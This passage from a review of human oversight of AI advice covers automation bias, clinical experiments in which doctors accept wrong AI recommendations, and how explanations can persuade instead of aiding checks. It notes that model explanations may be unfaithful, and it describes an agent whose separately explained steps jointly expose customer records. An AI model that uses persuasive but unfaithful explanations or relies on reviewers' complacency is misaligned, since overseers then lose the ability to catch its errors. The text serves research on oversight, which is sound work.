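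The doctors did not become much better at knowing when to accept the recommendation unchanged. They chose the exact recommended treatment 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent unaided, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But they were more selective about small changes, such as accepting the recommended fluids and adjusting the vasopressor. They chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation 39 per cent of the time with poor advice, compared with 26 per cent unaided, and 21 per cent of the time with good advice, compared with 49 per cent unaided.

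This is more encouraging about partial acceptance than the invented Q values were. A doctor can improve a roughly right treatment by changing one part, but the same change can ruin a treatment whose parts work only in combination. The six cases may have favoured small changes, because when the advice was poor, treatments one step from the recommendation were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Small changes would have helped less if the program's mistakes had been further from the best treatment.

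The expert ratings also limit what the experiment can show about unfamiliar plans. If the program had found a treatment that was better than the five experts realised, the researchers would have counted it as poor advice and given doctors credit for changing it. Patient records could in principle show that the treatment was better, but they are missing information. Only a trial that assigned patients to different treatments and tracked their outcomes would avoid both problems.

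Another planned study has a similar limit. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of a program that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. A Turing test checks whether people can tell a machine's work from a person's. Passing would give some reassurance that the program's plans contain no glaring errors. But a program that found a better but unfamiliar treatment might fail, because clinicians would notice that no doctor would have written its plan.

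### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in live care

A radiotherapy plan sets out how beams of radiation will reach a tumour while sparing the organs around it. Doctors can compare two plans partly by calculation, because software estimates the dose to each part of the body. That gives them a firmer standard than they have for sepsis treatment, but they must still decide how much risk to one organ to accept to protect another.

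The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* describes a 2021 study in which McIntosh and colleagues tested a program that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Clinicians who did not know which plans came from the program judged 89 per cent of its plans acceptable. In direct comparisons, they preferred its plan to a human planner's 72 per cent of the time. The program cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47.

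The program did well in simulation, but when the hospital began using it for real patients, the rate at which treating doctors chose its plans fell by 21 per cent, even though the plans scored better on the calculated measures and had passed a consensus review. A doctor choosing a plan for her own patient is responsible for the result, so she may want more evidence before accepting a plan she would not have designed. If she can tell which plan came from the program, she may also be reacting to its source. The fall alone does not show which explanation is right, or whether patients did worse with the plans doctors chose instead.

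The doctors who let 71 per cent of safe sepsis recommendations go ahead were treating a mannequin. They might have stopped more of them on a real ward, so acceptance rates from simulations call for caution.

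## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

In Festor and colleagues' simulation, intensive-care doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe sepsis doses that an AI recommended. It helped that they had prescribed their own doses before seeing the AI's, and that the unsafe doses were extreme. Reviewers can do much worse when they see the advice first and its errors are subtle.

Automation bias means accepting automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which leads reviewers to repeat the system's errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a dose that is far too high. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor might approve a normal dose without noticing that it interacts with a drug the patient already takes, because no warning appeared. Omissions may be harder to catch because the screen shows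 nothing to disagree with.

Most experiments on automation bias measure errors of commission by giving people advice that looks ordinary but is wrong. They therefore don't test how people respond to advice based on unfamiliar methods.

### How advice takes the place of a check

Suppose an AI system suggests pneumonia for a patient who is short of breath. A doctor reads the suggestion and then asks about cough and fever, and the patient has both. A blood clot in the lung can cause the same symptoms, but she doesn't examine the patient's legs, where swelling would have pointed to a clot. She has checked the suggestion only by looking for evidence that would support it.

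The first step in accepting a wrong recommendation is anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgements towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. In their final answers, they gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own earlier ones, and they relied on the AI more when time was short.

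Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI improved the experts' performance overall but led them to replace correct answers with wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

Advice can also change which evidence people look for and how they read it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, in which an AI system wrongly classified patients with a fictitious disease as either more or less sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive. They made the same mistake in the second, where the treatment did nothing.

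One possible reason is that the AI recommended more doses for the "sensitive" patients. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover with or without treatment, and a doctor treats 40 "sensitive" patients and 10 others. She will see 24 recoveries in the first group and 6 in the second. If she looks at the number of recoveries instead of the rate, following the advice will seem to confirm it.

Reviewers may also suspect an error but let it pass because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), explained automation bias and the related problem of complacency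 by how people divide their attention, since someone who expects the system to be right looks at something else.

### When errors are rare

Suppose checking a plan takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an uncaught error takes 4 hours to repair. If 5 plans in 100 are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 240 = 9.6 minutes of repairs. If only 1 in 100 is wrong, each check saves an average of 1.9 minutes, slightly less than the 2 minutes it takes. A reviewer who stops checking at that error rate is making a reasonable choice, provided repair time is the only harm.

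A reviewer usually has to estimate a system's error rate from her own checks. If 1 plan in 100 is wrong, she has a 67 per cent chance of finding no errors in 40 plans. If 5 in 100 are wrong, the chance is still 13 per cent, so some reviewers will conclude that a fairly unreliable system never fails. Once they stop checking, they can't tell whether the system has got worse. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) calls this "learned carelessness" and argues that experts are no better protected than amateurs.

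Reliable systems seem to make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still lead to fewer wrong approvals. If 100 of 1,000 plans are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 80, she approves 20 wrong plans, but if only 10 are wrong and she catches none, she approves 10.

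*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
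|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to think it was more accurate than it was. A system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time.

The table also mixes the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* separates the two by comparing people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Answering first may have protected these readers, but the two studies used different tasks, so the comparison can't establish that.

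### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Training in AI use does not reliably prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically.

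Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional diagnostic resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI has since superseded. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. The other 22 received recommendations without planted errors. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

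Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

| Measure | No planted errors | Planted errors | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points | −19.7 to −8.3 |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points | −26.6 to −10.0 |

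Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors. If the 14-point loss is an average over all six and the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The interval excludes a negligible effect, but 44 physicians and six cases are a narrow basis for predicting its size elsewhere. The trial shows that the course did not eliminate the problem, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the course helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional remedy with 72 physicians with AI training.

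### Bad advice from a machine or from anyone

Qazi and colleagues attributed the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. They argued that physicians might have made the same mistakes if a colleague had given them the same wrong diagnosis.

The trial cannot settle this, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. Researchers would need to give other physicians the same recommendations, with and without the planted errors, and attribute them to a human colleague. Zwaan and colleagues would be right if the errors did equal damage under both labels. If they did more damage under ChatGPT's name, that would mean physicians trusted ChatGPT more than a colleague.

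The physicians in the comparison group received error-free recommendations, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Measuring each effect separately would require a group of physicians who received no advice.

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) report experiments on hiring. In the first two, 370 students and 242 human resources employees decided whether each of 16 applicants met the criteria for a job. As controls, some participants received no advice and others received advice that the researchers attributed to a colleague. The rest received advice attributed to an AI system. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whichever source it was attributed to.

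| Participants | Correct with no advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

Wrong advice lowered students' scores by 11 or 12 percentage points compared with no advice, while right advice raised them by only 3 to 5. The harm from wrong advice did not differ significantly between advice labeled as human and advice labeled as AI. Students did slightly better overall when they thought the advice came from a human, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for factors such as attitudes to AI.

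Gaube and colleagues similarly found that inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. People had written all the advice in the experiment, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

This evidence favours Zwaan and colleagues, although a non-significant difference does not prove the labels had the same effect. The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If people accept wrong advice from anyone, warning them about machines addresses only part of the problem, and they also need a better way to test any recommendation.

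### When strangeness leads to deference

A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis of pneumonia because she knows how doctors diagnose pneumonia. If an AI system reaches its plan by a method she does not recognise, she may be unable to check it at all. She then has to rely on other cues, such as the system's reputation, its past success or how fluently it explains itself.

The same cues can lead her to approve or reject the same plan, depending on how many of the system's plans are sound. In the earlier example, strangeness was three times as common among unsound plans, and the approval threshold was 0.8. If 99 per cent of the system's plans are sound, the odds that any one plan is sound are 99 to 1. Strangeness divides those odds by three, to 33 to 1, or a 97 per cent chance, so she should approve the plan. If only 80 per cent are sound, the odds start at 4 to 1 and drop to 4 to 3, or a 57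 per cent chance, so she should reject the plan.

Reviewers can reasonably defer to a system with a good record, but that record may come almost entirely from familiar plans. A thousand correct recommendations for routine doses don't establish that the system is right about a kind of treatment it has never recommended before.

A small experiment on juries found that people rely on reputation when the content is too hard to judge. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a person's illness. They varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of his credentials. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive only when his testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what he said.

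In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested something closer to an unfamiliar method. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts and rate the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense there.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in rating from adding the equation |
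|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The increases for the last two groups were statistically significant. The equation did not impress the mathematicians, scientists and engineers, but they did not significantly mark the research down for it either. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience did not help. Knowing the specific method seems to be what matters, though Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training itself made the difference. Likewise, a senior doctor's general experience may not help them judge a plan from an unfamiliar algorithm.

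The equation was meaningless, so deferring to it was always a mistake, and the experiment does not show how people would treat a sound method they could not follow. Participants also had no answer of their own. The air traffic controllers in MUFASA usually did, and they accepted unfamiliar solutions less often than their own. One plausible explanation for the opposite results is that people reject a strange method when they already have an answer they trust and defer to it when they don't, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

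Experts also seem to resist wrong advice better when the task is part of their job. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined 13 studies for automation bias. Nine found it, and the four that did not all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online participants, who had little reason to review the advice carefully.

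Knowledge of AI has a less regular effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching could be right or wrong, so these figures measure willingness to defer, not accuracy.

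The same experiment included harder rounds, in which participants had less time or could not see one of the aircraft's identifying features. They switched slightly more often in these rounds, whether the advice came from a person or an AI. People deferred more when they were less able to check the advice, even though the method of identifying aircraft was familiar.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point. The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' training may explain the difference,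 but they had also done better in the practice rounds, and the public had taken part three years earlier.

A cue such as "extensively tested" helps only if the testing covered the kind of plan under review. Fluency is an even weaker cue, because a language model can write just as confidently when its answer is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose increases automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

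Heavy workload appears to make reviewers more likely to accept AI recommendations. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, and in MUFASA, air traffic controllers accepted more advisories when traffic was heavy. But other research on time pressure has produced mixed results, and the pathologists were estimating a familiar quantity, so their behaviour may not generalise to plans built from unfamiliar methods.

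Accountability could make reviewers more or less likely to accept an unfamiliar plan. Doctors have a reason to reject a strange plan if they must justify every departure from the guidelines, but a reason to approve it if they must justify every override of the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, but that doesn't establish which effect accountability has when the method is unfamiliar.

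### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers of high-risk AI systems must supply them in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. Under the original Act, this requirement would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

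Awareness alone may not be enough, as the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests.

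## What explanations do to approval

Reviewers who know about automation bias can still repeat an AI system's errors, so many developers also show them the system's reasons. Good reasons might persuade reviewers to accept a sound plan that looks strange, and they might notice a flaw in an ordinary-looking plan when the reasoning is weak, but an explanation can also persuade them to approve a bad plan.

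### Checking and persuasion

An explanation can make a plan cheaper to check, or it can make the plan more convincing without helping anyone check it. Suppose a check takes t minutes and catches a share s of errors, and an uncaught error costs L minutes. If the reviewer thinks the plan has a probability e of being wrong, checking it is worth her time when

t < e × s × L

In the earlier example, when only 1 plan in 100 was wrong, a check took 2 minutes and saved an average of 1.9 minutes, so it was not quite worthwhile. If an explanation showed the reviewer where to look and cut the check to 30 seconds, checking would be worthwhile again.

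A merely convincing explanation lowers e, the overseer's estimate of the risk that a plan is wrong. Suppose 5 plans in 100 are wrong, so that each check would save an average of 9.6 minutes, but fluent explanations persuade her that only 1 in 100 is. She stops checking and loses an average of 7.6 minutes per plan, after subtracting the time a check takes.

Overseers can reasonably trust a plan more because its explanation is good, if unsound plans usually come with weaker explanations. The quality of the explanation is then evidence about the plan, much as strangeness was with the old planner. It stops being evidence if the system can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

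In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of making an AI's answers easier to check. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route to the suggested exit. A route to a wrong exit had to cross a wall, so participants could find the error by following the route.

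Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy ones. Explanations that took more effort to use helped less, and people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the task paid more. The researchers argue that many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations partly because those explanations did not make checking much easier.

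A maze suits explanation unusually well because a valid route proves that the exit is right. Few medical or operational decisions come with such a proof, but the principle still suggests how to interpret other experiments. If an explanation makes checking easier, people should accept more right advice and less wrong advice, whereas an explanation that only persuades them should lead them to accept more of both.

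### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a few similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed from their unaided answers.

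| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations made the AI's advice about 50% more influential, whether it was right or wrong, as we would expect if they worked by persuasion. Participants lost 14.6 points from wrong advice without explanations and 21.1 points with them, but that difference alone could be due to chance (p = 0.108, after adjusting for participants' characteristics). There is better evidence that written explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice, from 23.2 points to 34.5 (p = 0.032).

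Participants were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did and about 9 points more than similar images did.

GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, produced the written explanations, but a different model had made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with the other model's diagnosis and asked it for reasons, even when the diagnosis was wrong. It rarely invented features of the skin, but it often cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present. For one harmless mole that the other model had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves did not match in shape. The researchers had told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and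 they acknowledge that their instructions may have made it sound more confident.

Written explanations raised accuracy most overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the ten photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on the two it got wrong. But if a mistake caused by wrong advice does four times as much harm as right advice does good, the explanations do slightly more harm than good. The type of mistake matters too. Nearly all of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, while accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

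Participants' average confidence rose by about 2 points whether they saw the AI's answer with a written explanation or the answer alone. But when the AI was wrong, their confidence predicted their accuracy less well if they had read a written explanation.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in each photograph, and could enter up to three diagnoses. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI and about 33 per cent with it. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance.

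Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the physicians were right 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. They also left much of the right advice unused, which suggests that they may have resisted the AI in general and not just its errors.

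For a fairer test of expertise, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they got a diagnosis right only when the AI did. After adjusting for other differences, they found students were 6.7 percentage points more likely than physicians to be deferential. This supports the idea that expertise protects people from deferring to AI, but the measure also counts people who found the photographs too hard. Without any advice, someone with an 11.5 per cent chance of recognising each condition would get both of two photographs wrong 78 per cent of the time.

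Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI. This would be useful in practice, because a physician who knows when she might be wrong can ask a specialist.

### Showing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half made their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden, so that both groups made two decisions.

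Final accuracy was almost the same whether or not the advice came first, differing by 0.5 points among lay people (p = 0.65) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.57). More participants were deferential when the advice came first. The increase averaged 8.4 points among lay people and reached 19 points among physicians who read written explanations, but neither increase was statistically significant.

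In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu describes the deference among these physicians as "particularly strong", and the paper recommends that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This experiment supports that recommendation only weakly, though there may be good reasons to follow it.

### Explanation formats in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported a more favourable result for written explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone, while the others had advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

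| Format of the advice | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors. It fits that conclusion that radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion much more often when the AI gave a list of five diagnoses than when it gave its reasoning. They may have assumed that the right answer had to be on the list.

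The comparison with a single unexplained diagnosis fits less well. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91 per cent of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94 per cent if it contained errors. If they were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, flawed reasoning should have made them more hesitant. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan.

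The format also changed the quality of the advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for an answer alone. That one case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the two groups' accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after adjusting statistically for whether the diagnoses and explanations were right. It had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, although leaving out the other cases also made a difference harder to detect.

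Explanations can help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with a standard AI system. The benefit was small but statistically significant, and the system's explanations somewhat resembled a dermatologist's.

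### Explanations that should reveal an error

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would expose a biased model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw advice from standard models in some cases and from deliberately biased models in others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Randomly chosen clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the advice. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease.

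Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without advice. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Advice from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to bias, and that difference could be due to chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps contained a clue to the error, but to use it clinicians needed to notice the highlighted area, know it was irrelevant and conclude that they should disregard the advice.

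Reviewers may also pay little attention to an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 of the doctors in the sepsis simulation looked. Each recommendation came with four explanations, including the most important patient measurements and the predicted change in the risk of death. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their gaze settled on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

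The doctors had little reason to look longer at the explanations, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers kept them constant to simplify the experiment and list this as a limitation. Doctors stopped most of the unsafe doses, so they must have relied mainly on something other than the explanations, probably their own knowledge of reasonable doses. The experiment cannot show whether they would have used explanations that contained signs of the error.

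Doctors rated the explanations as fairly useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. A developer who relies on a satisfaction survey could therefore keep an explanation that reviewers like but rarely look at.

### Faithful and intelligible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the plan, and intelligible if the overseer can follow it. An explanation of a familiar method can easily be both. An air traffic controller who turns one aircraft to pass behind another can say so, and her colleagues will recognise the reasoning. An explanation of an unfamiliar method is harder to make both faithful and intelligible.

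The AI Clinician recommends the sepsis treatment with the highest expected value. A faithful explanation of a recommendation would describe which of 750 states the patient was in, what had happened to earlier patients in that state, and which later doses its estimate was based on. A doctor could not check all of this at the bedside. A more intelligible explanation might be that the patient's blood pressure had stayed low despite fluids. The doctor could check that, but it might have little to do with why the program recommended the dose, which could be a misleading pattern in the records.

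GPT-4V's explanations in the dermatology experiments were intelligible but not faithful, because a different model had made the diagnoses. Even a model's explanation of its own answer may not be faithful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that explanations do not always match what led a model to its decision. Training can also reward a model for writing reasons that people find convincing.

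In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that came much closer to the model's actual method. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. The model instead compared parts of the image with parts of its training images and based its estimate on the closest matches. Its explanations showed the matching parts side by side.

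The model compared each image with 65 stored examples, too many to show a clinician, and the four most important accounted for 42 per cent of its reasoning. To make the explanations manageable, the researchers removed weaker connections until four examples accounted for an average of 80 per cent, so an explanation limited to those four still left out about a fifth of what had produced the estimate.

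The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days without the model to 15.7 days with its estimates. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and the clinicians had also had more practice by then. Individual results varied widely. With explanations, two people's average errors fell by 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6. Those who said the explanations helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as experience or attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit.

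One participant called the explanations "very confusing". She wrote that the model sometimes relied on an area too unclear for a person to interpret, though "maybe the algorithm can". She could not tell whether the model had found a real signal that people miss or was responding to noise. Reviewers of any unfamiliar method may face the same problem, because a faithful explanation can show that the system relied on something odd but not whether that was a mistake.

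Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians trusted the model less because its explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves. Their study is one of the few that consider how unfamiliar a method is as well as how opaque it is, but it did not test this suggestion. All the clinicians saw the same type of explanation, and none had used heat maps to analyse images before, so the format may have confused them more than the method did. The task was also unfamiliar, since they do not normally estimate age by eye.

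The model's error averaged 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 for the clinicians with all the help available. The clinicians would have done better to follow the model more closely, whether or not they understood it. One participant wrote that evidence of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation she needed. That is reasonable if the evidence covers cases like the one she is assessing.

### Checking the result instead of the method

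An explanation can help a reviewer check a plan without describing how the system found it. In the maze experiments, the route showed whether the exit was right, regardless of how the AI had chosen it. An air traffic controller might use the predicted paths of two aircraft to check that they will stay 5 nautical miles apart, without knowing why the system picked a turn. This works when checking a plan is easier than devising it and the reviewer can trust the information she uses. The second condition was not met in the Delft experiment, where the display of safe headings relied on the same faulty position data as the advice.

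Move 37 had no such shortcut, because its value became clear only about a hundred moves later. A sepsis dose is also hard to check, but an explanation could give the doctor a claim to test. If the program recommended little fluid because it predicted that the patient would not respond to more, the doctor could raise the patient's legs and watch for a response. A response would be a reason to doubt the plan. The lack of one would support that part of the reasoning, but would not prove that the dose was best.

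An explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning still matters when a reviewer cannot check the result. Suppose a biased model recommends antibiotics for an 85-year-old, and its explanation lists her cough and fever. She has both symptoms and the treatment may be right, but if the model based the recommendation on her age, it will also recommend antibiotics for other old people who do not need them. A reviewer who knew the real reason could be more careful with those cases.

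### Explaining a whole plan

Longer plans present problems that the tasks in these experiments did not. In most of the experiments, participants gave a diagnosis or an estimate that researchers could compare with a known answer. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study chose treatments, but only for the next hour, and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme.

A reviewer needs to know why the system rejected the alternatives, especially the one she would have chosen. A doctor who wants to give more fluid may accept every reason for starting a vasopressor and still think fluid should come first. To change her mind, the explanation would have to compare the two plans. None of the explanations in the dermatology or radiology trials compared one series of actions with another.

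Researchers also need to measure whether explanations reduce wrongful rejections of sound but unfamiliar plans. MAHALO came close by varying the level of transparency, which had no overall effect. The medical trials mixed right and wrong advice but did not vary how familiar the method was. A study could vary both whether the advice is right and how familiar the method is, and compare the effects of a faithful account of the method, reasons in the reviewer's own terms, and evidence that lets her check the result. A useful explanation would raise approval of sound unfamiliar plans without raising approval of unsound ones.

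The steps of a plan can also affect one another. An AI agent that copies customer records to a temporary folder, and later makes the folder public, could give a true and easily understood reason for each step. The reviewer could read both explanations carefully and still approve the plan without noticing that the two steps together expose the records.

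## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

Much of the research on how people approve an agent's work concerns coding agents. A programmer tells a coding agent what she wants, and it reads and edits files and runs commands on her computer until it finishes. Unlike a doctor reviewing a treatment, she may have to approve or reject dozens of actions in an afternoon, most of them trivial.

### From the plan to the single command

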